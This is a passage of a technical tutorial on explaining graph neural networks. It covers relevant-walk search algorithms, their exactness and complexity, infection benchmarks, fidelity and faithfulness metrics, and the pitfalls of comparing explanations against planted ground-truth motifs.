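**Biases** do not belong to any walk. Suppose the logit in the gene example includes a bias of 0.5, making it 1.5. GNN-GI still gives the routes 3 and −2 and leaves 0.5 unexplained. The GNN-LRP rule above has no bias in its denominator, so with $\gamma = 0$ it distributes the full 1.5 between the routes, giving them 4.5 and −3. Deleting the route through $a$ still lowers the logit by 3. GOAt is a related method whose scores are built from the same walks, as He and colleagues show, but it calculates the contribution of biases separately.

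In a nonlinear network, a walk's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. If $v$ applied a ReLU to its sum, the output would still be 1 and GNN-GI would still give the route through $a$ a relevance of 3, but removing that route would lower the output by only 1, to 0. Some networks also need a different target for the explanation. To explain a predicted dipole moment, which is the length of a vector, Schnake and colleagues had to use the vector's component along its predicted direction as the target.

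In a GAT, a node $u$ influences its neighbour $v$ through the content of its message and through the attention weights, including the weights on other nodes' messages. If these weights are treated as fixed, the explanation credits $u$ only for the message's content. Xiong and colleagues describe one such convention, which sends no relevance to the neurons that compute attention. Similarly, if a GCN's degree weights are held fixed, walk scores measure the effect of suppressing messages, which can differ from the effect of deleting parts of the graph.

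**The propagation rule** is another choice, which normalising the scores does not settle. Schnake and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ in the two layers of their synthetic GIN, $\gamma = 3$ for sentences and the equivalent of $\gamma = 0$ for molecules. A user should report these settings and repeat the analysis with $\gamma = 0$ to check whether a nonzero $\gamma$ had removed any negative walks. Removing the edge copies on the highest-scoring walks then tests whether the model depends on those walks, though each removal also blocks every other walk that uses the same copy.

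## Finding the most influential paths without listing them all

Users have to find the highest-scoring walks before they can test them. In a four-layer network, a walk is a sequence of five nodes, so a graph of 1,000 nodes allows up to $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ walks. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) estimate that scoring every walk in such a graph would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

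That estimate seems to include sequences that jump between unconnected nodes. These graphs have about four incoming edges per node. If each node also uses its own vector, only about $5^4 = 625$ four-layer walks end at each node, and a computer can score them one by one. Denser graphs require search. With 50 neighbours per node, about 6.8 million four-layer walks end at each node. If every node sends to every other, as in some newer designs, the number is $10^{12}$.

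### Walks through nodes and walks through neurons

A node's vector has several entries, or neurons, so there are two kinds of walk to search for. A node-level walk specifies one node per layer. A neuron-level walk also specifies one neuron inside each of those nodes. The relevance of a node-level walk is the sum of the relevances of the neuron-level walks inside it. With 32 neurons per node, one input feature and one output, a four-layer node-level walk contains $32^3 = 32{,}768$ neuron-level walks.

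The best walk of one kind need not lie inside the best walk of the other kind. Suppose two node-level walks, A and B, each contain two neuron-level walks:

| Node-level walk | Relevance of its neuron-level walks | Largest one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and −2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

A neuron-level search returns the walk with relevance 3, which runs through the nodes of A, even though B is the more relevant route through the graph. Because neurons have no meaning outside the model, an epidemiologist tracing an infection wants B.

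### Exact search at the neuron level

The relevance of a neuron-level walk is a product with one factor per step, and this makes an exact search possible. The best way to get from a given neuron to the output does not depend on how the walk reached that neuron. One can therefore start at the output and work backwards, storing only the best continuation for each neuron. This is the max-product algorithm, a relative of the sum-product algorithm that Xiong and colleagues had used to score subgraphs. The search, which they call EMP-neu, computes

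$$\mu_a^{(l-1)} = \max_b\ |T_{ab}|\ \mu_b^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is a neuron in layer $l-1$, $b$ runs over the neurons of all nodes in layer $l$, and $T_{ab}$ is the share of $b$'s relevance that passes back to $a$ under the GNN-LRP rule. The search also records which $b$ gave the maximum. When it reaches the input, it picks the neuron with the largest $\mu$ and follows the records forward to the output.

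The search uses absolute values because factors can be negative, so the continuation with the larger product does not always give the larger full product. For example, if two continuations from a neuron have products 3 and −5, and the step into that neuron has a factor of −2, the full products are −6 and 10. With absolute values, the search finds the strongest walk of either sign. To find the most positive walk instead, it could store both the largest and the smallest product at each neuron, since the best walk through that neuron must use one of the two.

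One walk is rarely enough, so EMP-neu finds the top $K$. Suppose the best walk is $(s, a, c, v)$. Every other walk to $v$ either starts elsewhere, or starts at $s$ but does not go to $a$ next, or starts with $s$ and $a$ but does not go to $c$ next. The search finds the best walk in each of these groups, which takes little computation because it has already stored the best continuation from every neuron. The best of these is the second-best walk overall. To find the third, the search splits that walk's group in the same way. The user can stop at any point, so $K$ does not have to be fixed in advance.

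Xiong and colleagues prove that this procedure is exact and runs in polynomial time. On a graph from BA-2Motifs, it found the 100 strongest neuron-level walks in 3.4 seconds. Listing every walk took over three hours and produced the same ranking.

To return only positive walks, EMP-neu discards negative walks and continues until it has $K$ positive ones. In ten molecules from the 188-molecule MUTAG dataset, more than half of the strongest walks were positive when the rule's parameter $\gamma$ was at least 0.2. But in one BA-2Motifs graph, the 64 strongest walks were all negative, so a user who asked for only positive walks would miss the strongest evidence that the model used.

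### Node-level search by averaging

The same method doesn't work for node-level walks, because their relevance is a sum over neurons. The best continuation from a node can depend on which of its neurons the earlier part of the walk feeds, and a backward search hasn't reached that part yet.

AMP-ave, the second method of Xiong and colleagues, makes an approximation at this point. For each node $u$ and each possible next node $w$, it computes the vector of relevance that would reach the neurons of $u$:

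$$r^{u,w} = T^{u,w}\, r^{w}$$

where $r^w$ is the vector already stored for $w$ and $T^{u,w}$ is the matrix of shares between the two nodes. It then keeps the $w$ for which the entries of $r^{u,w}$ have the largest sum, and stores that vector for $u$. The choice ignores how the relevance is distributed over the neurons, but the stored vector does not, so the final score of a walk is correct.

Choosing by the sum is safe if every neuron of $u$ passes its relevance back to any earlier node in the same proportions. This means the columns of each matrix must be similar enough that replacing them with their average would not change the choice. Xiong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the nonzero columns and their average, and the mean was above 0.8 on four datasets.

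Xiong and colleagues also checked the search by listing every walk in ten graphs from each dataset. AMP-ave generally found the true top walks when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or more, or when $\gamma$ fell from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last. Its accuracy was low with LRP-0, which sets $\gamma = 0$ everywhere. They consider this a minor problem because few people use LRP-0 for GNNs. The low accuracy matters more to someone who plans to test the result by removing edges, since a positive $\gamma$ can hide the effects of removal.

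AMP-ave's error has no bound. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping neurons with similar columns into clusters and searching over the clusters. This would make the assumption more accurate, but the amount of computation would grow with the number of clusters raised to the power of the depth.

### What "exact" means in the longest-path algorithm

He and colleagues noticed that this kind of search is a standard problem in disguise. The computation graph has no cycles, and finding the best path through a graph without cycles is easy if each edge has a fixed score. Their Theorem 5.2 states that one can compute the most relevant node-level walk exactly, in time proportional to

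$$L\,(|V| + |E|)$$

multiplied by the cost of one matrix multiplication. This applies to any GNN without skip connections, which are links that carry a node's vector past one or more layers.

The improvement in speed is real. Xiong and colleagues count every pair of nodes in their running time, which is a million per layer in a graph of 1,000 nodes. He and colleagues count only nodes and edges, which is about 5,000 if the same graph has four edges per node. They point out that this tighter count also applies to the basic versions of EMP-neu and AMP-ave.

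The claim of exactness is a different matter. Their Algorithm 1 also works backwards from the output. For each node copy, it stores one vector $g$, the gradient of the output along the best continuation found so far. A continuation's score is $g \cdot x$, where $x$ is the node's activation vector, and the algorithm keeps the continuation with the higher score. (The printed comparison has the wrong sign and would never store anything.)

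A small example shows how this can go wrong. Node $u$ has two neurons with activations 1 and 0.4. It sends to $a$ and $b$, and both send to the target $v$. The gradient vector is $(3, 0)$ along the route through $a$ and $(2, 2)$ along the route through $b$. The scores at $u$ are

$$(3, 0) \cdot (1, 0.4) = 3, \qquad (2, 2) \cdot (1, 0.4) = 2.8$$

so Algorithm 1 keeps the route through $a$ and forgets the other. Now suppose that the activations of $u$ came from eleven input nodes. Ten of them each contributed $(0.1, 0)$, and the eleventh, $s$, contributed $(0, 0.4)$. The complete walks have these scores:

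| Start of the walk | Through a | Through b |
|---|---|---|
| each of the ten | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| s | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum over all eleven | 3 | 2.8 |

The most relevant walk is $(s, u, b, v)$, with a score of 0.8. Algorithm 1 returns one of the walks that score 0.3, because it chooses the route that is better for all eleven inputs together instead of the best single walk. Such vectors can occur in an ordinary GNN, because the ReLUs can switch off different neurons in $a$ and $b$.

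The proof in the appendix relies on the longest-path algorithm, which requires that the best continuation from a node be the same whatever came before it. This is true when each node has a single number, as a neuron does, but not when it has a vector. The score of the walk that the algorithm returns is still "exact", because the algorithm multiplies the matrices along that walk without averaging, but the walk is not guaranteed to be the highest-scoring one.

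AMP-ave makes the same mistake here. The relevance vectors at $u$ are $(3, 0)$ through $a$ and $(2, 0.8)$ through $b$, which sum to 3 and 2.8. If the network has no biases and both methods use LRP-0, the sum that AMP-ave compares always equals $g \cdot x$, so in theory the two methods make the same choices.

The example also shows a weakness in the similarity check. If $u$ adds up what the inputs send, each matrix between an input and $u$ has two columns, one of which is all zeros. The check leaves out the column of zeros, and the other column points in the same direction as the average, so the similarity is 1 even though the search fails.

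Asking for more walks doesn't necessarily help. Splitting the search space as AMP-ave does would return the ten walks with 0.3 first, then the ten with 0.2, then the walk from $s$ through $a$, and the best walk last of the 22. EMP-neu would find the best walk immediately if only one neuron is on in each of $a$ and $b$, because the strongest neuron-level walk also has a score of 0.8.

### Why no fast method is always right

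There is strong reason to think that no efficient algorithm always finds the best node-level walk. Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier (2021), in *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width*, studied the problem of choosing between two matrices at each step so that the final product, applied to fixed vectors at both ends, reaches a given value. They proved that this problem is NP-complete even for 2×2 matrices, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

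Their proof uses rotations. Each whole number in a list gets two matrices that turn a vector by a matching angle, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When one matrix is chosen for each number, the vector ends up where it started only if the clockwise and anticlockwise numbers have equal sums. Choosing the right matrices therefore means dividing the list into two groups with equal sums, which is a classic hard problem. Jantsch and colleagues also extend the result to three-by-three matrices without negative entries, so negative relevance is not the only source of difficulty.

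This exact problem can arise in a GNN. If two nodes each send messages to both nodes in every layer, and each node's messages have their own weight matrix, as in a network with two types of edge, then each step of a walk is a choice between two matrices. So Theorem 5.2 can't hold for every GNN it is meant to cover, unless P = NP.

This does not rule out an exact search in practice. The problem becomes hard as the number of layers grows, but for a fixed small depth, listing all the walks takes polynomial time. An ordinary GCN is also more constrained than a set of arbitrary matrices, because all its edges in a layer share one weight matrix. Still, *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) shows that a similar problem in probability models is hard. There, one maximises over some variables while summing over others, much as a node-level search maximises over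 nodes and sums over neurons. This is NP-complete even when the variables are connected without loops, and even a rough approximation is hard.

The obvious fix is to store more than one vector per node. In the example, neither $(3, 0)$ nor $(2, 2)$ is larger in both entries, so one would keep both and find the walk with 0.8. If everything that arrives from earlier layers is nonnegative, one can safely drop a vector when another is at least as large in every entry. The number of remaining vectors can still grow very large. Route planners face the same problem when they look for routes that are both short and cheap, and Bökler and Mutzel (2016), in *Tree-Deletion Pruning in Label-Correcting Algorithms for the Multiobjective Shortest Path Problem*, note that the number of undominated results can be exponential. Keeping a fixed number of vectors per node, say ten, limits the computation but no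 longer guarantees finding the most influential walk.

### Two infection experiments

Both groups tested their searches on a task called Infection, but they set it up so differently that the results are not comparable:

| | First experiment (2023) | Second experiment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes | 100, of which 20 for testing | 5, of which 1 for testing |
| Infected at the start | 20 nodes | 50 nodes |
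| What the four-layer GNN predicts | whether a node is infected after four steps, if each contact transmits with probability 0.6 | how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one |
| Accuracy of the GNN | 82.51% | 100% |
| Correct path | the chain that infected the node in the simulation | the only shortest path from an infected node |
| What counts as success | the correct path is among the top five walks | the top walk is the correct path |
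| Result | AMP-ave 94.22% | Algorithm 1 99.07%, AMP-ave 91.12% |

In the first experiment, chance determines which of several possible chains infects a person, so no model can be right every time. Xiong and colleagues estimate the best possible accuracy at 83.1%, which the GNN nearly reaches. Because several chains are possible, it also makes sense to allow five walks. In one example, three chains could have infected the target, and these were AMP-ave's top three walks. AMP-ave did much better than two simpler methods that assemble walks from edges with high Integrated Gradients scores.

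It was also fast. These are times in seconds on a laptop processor:

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 | 2.574 | 86.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, edges only | 0.124 | 0.514 |
| GNNExplainer, edges only | 0.371 | 60.6 |

The second experiment involves no randomness. He and colleagues left out nodes with several shortest paths and nodes five or more steps away. Algorithm 1 took 8.1 seconds and AMP-ave took 8.2. He and colleagues show one case in which AMP-ave left the correct path in the third layer and Algorithm 1 did not.

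The difference of eight percentage points is hard to explain if the two methods make the same choices in theory. He and colleagues used gradients, which they describe as equivalent to LRP-0, and attribute the gap to averaging. The gap could also come from biases in the network or from how they implemented AMP-ave. All the results come from one trained model and one test graph. They are good evidence that Algorithm 1 works well on this task, but weaker evidence that it is the better algorithm in general.

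Neither experiment shows whether the search found the most relevant walk. Both compare the result with the true path of infection, and the two match only if the model uses the true path, the relevance scores reflect this, and the search finds the walk with the highest score. With only about 625 walks per node, He and colleagues could have listed them all and checked separately whether the search found the highest-scoring one.

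### Deep networks and graph transformers

Path search would be most useful in deep networks, which have the most walks, but the methods cover these networks least well. *Adaptive Depth Aggregation in Graph Transformers for Long-Range Graph Reasoning* (2026) describes how designers keep deep GNNs trainable by adding residual and dense connections, which are kinds of skip connection. A residual connection around a single layer causes little difficulty, because it acts like one more arrow from a node to itself. With longer skips, a walk no longer has one node per layer. One could extend the search to such walks, because the computation graph still has no cycles, but Theorem 5.2 does not cover them.

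A deep network may also make little use of long paths. An eight-layer network can receive information from eight steps away, but *Reachability is not enough* (2026) notes that this only makes communication possible, and measures how strongly inputs at each distance affect a trained model's predictions. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a formal measure of range because a popular benchmark labels its tasks long-range based on graph size and intuition about the domain. Neither measure identifies individual paths, but if inputs more than three steps away have almost no effect, a user has little reason to search for a seven-step path unless strong positive and negative paths might be cancelling out.

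In a graph transformer, every node can receive information from every other node in a single layer, weighted by attention, so a path through the model need not follow the edges of the input graph. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) combines the attention weights within each layer into one matrix and multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Suppose that in the first layer $a$ attends to $u$ with weight 0.6 and $b$ attends to $u$ with weight 0.2, and in the second layer $v$ attends to $a$ and $b$ with weight 0.5 each. The product's entry for $u$ and $v$ is $0.5 \cdot 0.6 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.4$. Because this entry adds the two routes together, it shows that information from $u$ reaches $v$ but not which nodes it passes through.

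*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), which concerns transformers in general, treats the layers as a network of pipes and computes the maximum flow from the outputs to the inputs. If the weights in the example were pipe capacities, the route through $a$ could carry 0.5 and the route through $b$ 0.2, for a total of 0.7. The method scores inputs using these flows, and it too combines all the routes.

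The route with the largest product of attention weights is easy to find exactly with the max-product algorithm, because each weight is one nonnegative number. Here, it is the route through $a$. But that route may not be the most influential, because attention weights leave out the content of the messages, and a route with high attention can carry a message of zero.

*MINAR* (2026) searches for circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out a task. It represents each neuron once instead of once per node of the input graph. A circuit can show which parts of the model perform a step of an algorithm, but not a path through the input graph, such as which person infected whom.

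### Choosing K and testing a path

The following procedure fits the strengths and weaknesses of these methods:

1. **Count the walks that end at the target.** This takes one quick pass through the layers. If there are only a few thousand, score them all and skip the search.
2. **Collect candidates from more than one search.** EMP-neu and AMP-ave fail in different cases, so run both if memory allows. EMP-neu needs about a billion numbers per layer for 1,000 nodes with 32 neurons each, while AMP-ave can manage with about a million. Then compute the exact node-level relevance of every candidate and rank them again. If a walk that came late in the search moves to the top, the search has made at least one wrong choice, and it is worth storing more vectors per node.
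3. **Keep the negative walks.** For a mutagenic molecule, AMP-ave's top ten walks showed an NH₂ group attached to a carbon ring. The full set of walks also showed carbon atoms that counted against the prediction.
4. **Merge walks that follow the same path.** If a node uses its own vector, information can wait there for a layer. A two-step path in a four-layer network then corresponds to six walks, which differ only in when the information moves. Add up their relevance before comparing paths.
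5. **Increase $K$ until the next path adds little.** A reasonable rule is to stop when its relevance falls below a tenth of the largest, but never to stop in the middle of a tie. In one BA-2Motifs graph, the 54 strongest neuron-level walks all had a relevance of 0.1295 to four decimal places, so the "top walk" was an accident of rounding.

Testing a single walk starts with suppressing every message not on it, which leaves one edge copy per layer, so no other walk can reach the target. In a linear network without biases, the resulting logit equals the walk's relevance with $\gamma = 0$. With ReLUs, the logit can be much lower, because other messages may have kept the neurons on the walk active. The relevance then describes the walk's role in the full computation, but the walk is not sufficient on its own.

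The next step is to restore all the messages and suppress the walk's edge copies one at a time. The early copies are usually more informative than the late ones. With five arrows into each node, a copy in the last of four layers is part of 125 walks, so suppressing it may change the prediction whether or not the chosen walk matters, whereas a first-layer copy far from the target may be part of only one. Repeating the suppression on a few randomly chosen walks to the same target shows how large a change to expect by chance.

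## Checking whether an explanation is right

One tests an explanatory subgraph much as one tests a walk, by removing parts of the graph and running the model again.

### The two fidelity scores

Write $P(G)$ for the probability that the model gives the originally predicted class on graph $G$, and $S$ for the explanatory subgraph. The fidelity scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = P(G) - P(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = P(G) - P(S)$$

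$\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is the fall in probability after removing the explanation, so it measures necessity and should be high. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is the fall after removing everything else, so it measures sufficiency and should be close to zero. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) averages both over many graphs and defines a combined score, $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$.

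In the four-neighbour example, removing $\{a, b\}$ lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, so $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.612. Keeping only $\{a, b\}$ raises it to 0.953, so $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is −0.072. Published definitions differ on whether a negative value is good. With the signed version, $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ is 0.684, higher than the 0.612 the pair would get if it reproduced the original probability exactly. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute change, so the 0.072 counts as an error. The signed version is suitable for finding the evidence for a class, and the absolute version for explaining why the probability was 0.881.

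Both scores depend heavily on the size of the explanation. These are the averages for randomly chosen edges in the same example:

| Edges in the random explanation | Average $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Average $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0 |

Larger explanations do better on both scores even when their edges are chosen at random, so a fidelity score means little without a comparison to random explanations of the same size. The pair $\{a, b\}$ easily beats random pairs, scoring 0.612 against 0.203. If the explainer returns only connected subgraphs, the random ones should be connected too, because neighbouring edges often matter together.

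Adding irrelevant parts to an explanation also doesn't change its scores. The explanation $\{a, b, d\}$ has the same fidelity as $\{a, b\}$, although $d$ has no effect on the output.

### Graphs the model has never met

If deleting edges changes the prediction a lot, the model may have relied on those edges, or it may be responding oddly to a graph unlike those in its training data. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a mutagenic molecule whose explanation is an NO₂ group. The group has only two edges, so computing $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ means running the model on a graph far smaller than the molecules it was trained on.

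A made-up model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the logit for "mutagenic" is

$$z = 4n + 0.2m - 7$$

where $n$ is the number of intact NO₂ groups and $m$ is the number of bonds. If every training molecule has about 30 bonds, the last two terms always add up to about −1, so in practice the NO₂ group decides the class. For a 30-bond molecule with one NO₂ group, the logit is 3 and the probability is 0.953. On the NO₂ group alone, the logit is −2.6 and the probability is 0.069. The right explanation thus gets a terrible $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of 0.88, hardly better than the 0.95 of two irrelevant carbon bonds.

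Researchers have proposed three main remedies.

**Retraining.** *GInX-Eval* is designed to evaluate explanations on graphs that resemble the training data. Di Mauro and colleagues describe the method as retraining the model on the altered graphs. If an explainer's top-ranked edges are removed from both the training and test graphs, the model is tested on the kind of graph it was trained on. A fall in accuracy then shows that the missing edges carried information about the label that the rest of the graph could not replace.

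Retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different features. Suppose the original relied only on NO₂, but carbon rings also predict mutagenicity fairly well. With the NO₂ groups removed, the retrained model can learn to use the rings, and its accuracy may hardly fall. NO₂ would then appear unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. A retrained model can also learn to treat the explainer's choice of nodes as a code for the class. If an explainer marks a green node for one class and a violet node for the other, a model retrained on those explanations alone would classify perfectly. Zheng and colleagues also object that evaluators often cannot retrain the model because they have access only to its outputs.

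**Random partial deletion.** Robust Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and makes the deletions smaller. It tests sufficiency by keeping the explanation and deleting a random part of the rest, and necessity by deleting a random part of the explanation. It repeats each test many times and averages the changes. In the made-up model, deleting each edge outside the explanation with 10% probability gives a score of about 0.04 for the NO₂ group and about 0.18 for the two carbon bonds. The NO₂ group, which is the right explanation, now scores clearly better because most of the altered molecules still have 25 bonds or more.

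Zheng and colleagues report that, on synthetic and real datasets, their scores matched comparisons against a known answer more closely than ordinary fidelity scores did. This supports the method only to the extent that the known answers are reliable, and they also have problems.

Small deletions are also bad at detecting redundancy. Suppose a molecule has two NO₂ groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, and the explanation correctly contains all four bonds. If each bond is deleted with a probability of 10%, both groups break in only 3.6% of the samples, so the explanation looks almost unnecessary. Deleting all four bonds at once would show that they matter.

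Partial deletion does not fix the problem of padding either. Azzolin and colleagues prove that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation does not change its necessity score, because each relevant edge is still deleted with the same probability. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If the explanation has one relevant edge and the test deletes three, it deletes the relevant one 60% of the time in a five-edge explanation but only 10% of the time in a 30-edge one. They base this number on the average graph size in the dataset, because a number based on the individual graph would make the same explanation look more necessary in a larger graph.

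They tested this on explanations from GSAT, the self-explaining model that selects edges by adding noise. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the random-deletion score rose only from 18 to 21 out of 100, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

F-Fidelity is a compromise that, according to a summary by Di Mauro and colleagues, fine-tunes the existing model, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning on graphs with random edges missing can prepare the model for incomplete graphs without revealing which edges an explainer chose, so the model can't learn to predict labels from the pattern of deletions. The fine-tuned model also stays closer to the original than one trained from scratch. But its weights still change, so it may make predictions for different reasons. One can check for this by comparing it with the original on intact graphs and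 on graphs with a single edge deleted. If the two respond differently, the fine-tuned model is a poor substitute for the original.

None of these methods separates the two causes completely. Full deletion tests dependence most clearly but produces the graphs least like the training data. Partial deletion stays closer to that data but can miss joint effects. Running both takes little compute, and if their results disagree, the user can tell which problem to look for.

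### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Azzolin and colleagues show that most existing scores are versions of one formula. Each is computed by altering the graph while leaving either the explanation or the rest of the graph unchanged, measuring how much the output changes, and averaging the results. The scores differ in which alterations they allow and how they measure the change.

These details can decide the outcome. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, two choices of alterations give the same explanation sufficiency scores as far apart as the scale allows. They also compared three self-explaining designs on a dataset with planted motifs. The scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

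| Design | Sufficiency when mainly swapping in the rest of another graph | Sufficiency when deleting random edges |
|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |

The order of LECI and GSAT changes, but the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so this is mild evidence of a reversal. On test graphs from a different distribution, CIGA moved from last place to first under the swapping test, with a score of 85 ± 9. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank could choose whichever test made its explanations look best without disclosing its choice, so a faithfulness score reported without its settings is not much use to a customer or a regulator.

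Perfect faithfulness is not a sensible goal for every model either. Call an explanation strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output at all and every change to the explanation does. Now take an injective GNN, one that never gives the same output for two different computation graphs. The argument has three steps:

1. If an edge of the computation graph is outside the explanation, deleting it changes the output, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient.
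2. The explanation must therefore contain the whole computation graph. For a prediction about a whole graph, that is the entire input.
3. The computation graph depends on the input and the number of layers, but not on the learned weights. Two models that have learned opposite rules therefore have the same strictly faithful explanation.

The four-neighbour network is not injective, because removing $d$, or removing $b$ and $c$ together, does not change its output. But if the messages were 2, 1.03, −0.99 and 0.01, all 16 subsets would have different sums. The only strictly faithful explanation would then be all four edges, even though removing $d$ would change the probability by only 0.001.

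The result depends on counting every change in probability, however small. Someone who cares only about the predicted class, or who ignores changes below 0.01, can still get a small and informative explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this and suggest aiming for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the computation graph. Before running the test, the user must then decide how much change to tolerate, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can be set so that the explanation passes.

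### When a planted motif is the wrong answer key

Comparing an explanation with a known motif requires no deletions, and Zheng and colleagues give a good reason to expect it to work. Suppose a small motif almost determines the label and the best possible error is small. They prove that any two-class model with close to the best possible accuracy then also has a small explanation that carries almost all the information about its predictions. However, their proof assumes that a graph containing another graph's explanation must have that same explanation, which excludes graphs with two alternative motifs. They also do not prove that the model uses the whole motif.

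In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) examined how comparing an explanation with ground truth can fail. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified, and later work gives concrete examples.

A model can learn one motif and assign all other graphs to the other class by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a GNN built from decision trees, which makes its rules readable. When trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, the model learned only what a house is and predicted "cycle" whenever it found no house. Its explanations were correct for houses but not for cycles. No explainer could have traced a "cycle" prediction to the cycle, because the model's predictions did not depend on it.

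**Redundant evidence.** A model may need only part of the motif to predict the class correctly. For example, a house motif is a square with a triangle on top, and a model might rely only on the triangle. A perfect explanation would then contain three of the house's six edges, but an evaluator who expects all six would conclude that the explainer missed half of them.

An explainer can score well on BA-Shapes by ignoring the model and highlighting the edges nearest to the target, because every node of a house is within two steps of every other. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that simple baselines such as PageRank, which ranks nodes by their position in the graph, almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic datasets. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that even a random node or edge can recover some of the planted answers.

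An explainer that fails to return the motif may be right, because an inaccurate model may not have learned it. Even an accurate model can use a shortcut. In the Tree-Cycles dataset, *DT+GNN* found nodes with exactly two neighbours and then the nodes connected to them, which was enough to separate the cycles from the tree, so the model never had to check that the six nodes formed a closed loop. A model's architecture can also force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif, which a faithful explanation must then include.

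Faber and colleagues responded with three synthetic tasks to avoid these problems, including the infection task and the comparison of red and blue neighbours. No explainer they tested did well on all three. In the infection task, a node with two equally short paths from infected nodes has no single right answer. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) therefore scored explanations only for nodes with a unique shortest path, which left 1,057 of 5,000 nodes in its two-layer experiment. He and colleagues applied the same restriction. It makes the answer key reliable but excludes predictions with several possible reasons, which are often the hardest to explain.

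A model that highlights the right motif may still use other parts of the graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for self-explaining models meant to work on new kinds of data. If the highlighted subgraph is exactly the part that stays constant across kinds of data but is not strictly sufficient, changes elsewhere in the graph can still alter the prediction, so the model's behaviour needs testing even when the motif matches.

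### The 2026 comparison without planted answers

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a comparison of eight explainers that uses no answer keys. It covers five datasets, each used for predictions about both nodes and edges. They explained 100 predictions per task for each two-layer GCN or GAT. Many of the measurements require repeated runs, so they produced about two million explanations in total.

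They measured four things. Time is the number of seconds per explanation. Effective compactness is the number of top-ranked edges one has to delete before the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. Stability compares two explanations of the same prediction. Pertinence is a deletion test with a random baseline built in:

$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[C_{\text{expl}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big]$$

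Here $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ deletions, made in the explainer's order or a random order, and $K$ is the effective compactness. The result is averaged over up to 100 random orders. Similar measures apply to node features, which are replaced instead of deleted.

| Explainer | Edge pertinence, node classes | Edge pertinence, node values | Edge pertinence, edge classes | Edge pertinence, edge values | Seconds, node values |
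|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 2.44 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 7.89 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient and needs one forward and one backward pass. On edges, it performs almost the same as Integrated Gradients and clearly better than both learned masks. For an edge with weight 1, the score is just the edge's gradient. Saliency also uses gradients but usually drops their sign, which probably explains why it does worse. Without the sign, an edge that counts against the prediction can rank near the top, and deleting it strengthens the prediction instead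 of weakening it.

GNNExplainer came much closer to the two leading methods on node features, with a feature pertinence of 0.90 in node classification compared with their 0.94. Edge compactness also differed little. On the same task, changing the prediction took an average of 37.0 edge deletions with Integrated Gradients and 42.8 with GNNExplainer, with standard deviations above 20, so even the best ranking did not usually give a short explanation.

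GNNExplainer learns its mask from gradients that pass through the model, so Nerini and colleagues can't be right to suggest that it does worse because it cannot access the model's internals and relies on random perturbations. A likelier reason is that it optimizes for sufficiency, while pertinence deletes the top edges and so tests necessity. Its masks also record little about the size of an edge's effect.

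Even the best ranking can have a pertinence below 1, because ties count as failures. In the four-neighbour example, the best order deletes $a$ and then $b$. A random order ties with it a quarter of the time after one deletion and a sixth of the time after two. If a logit of 0 does not count as a change of class, the best ranking therefore scores 0.79.

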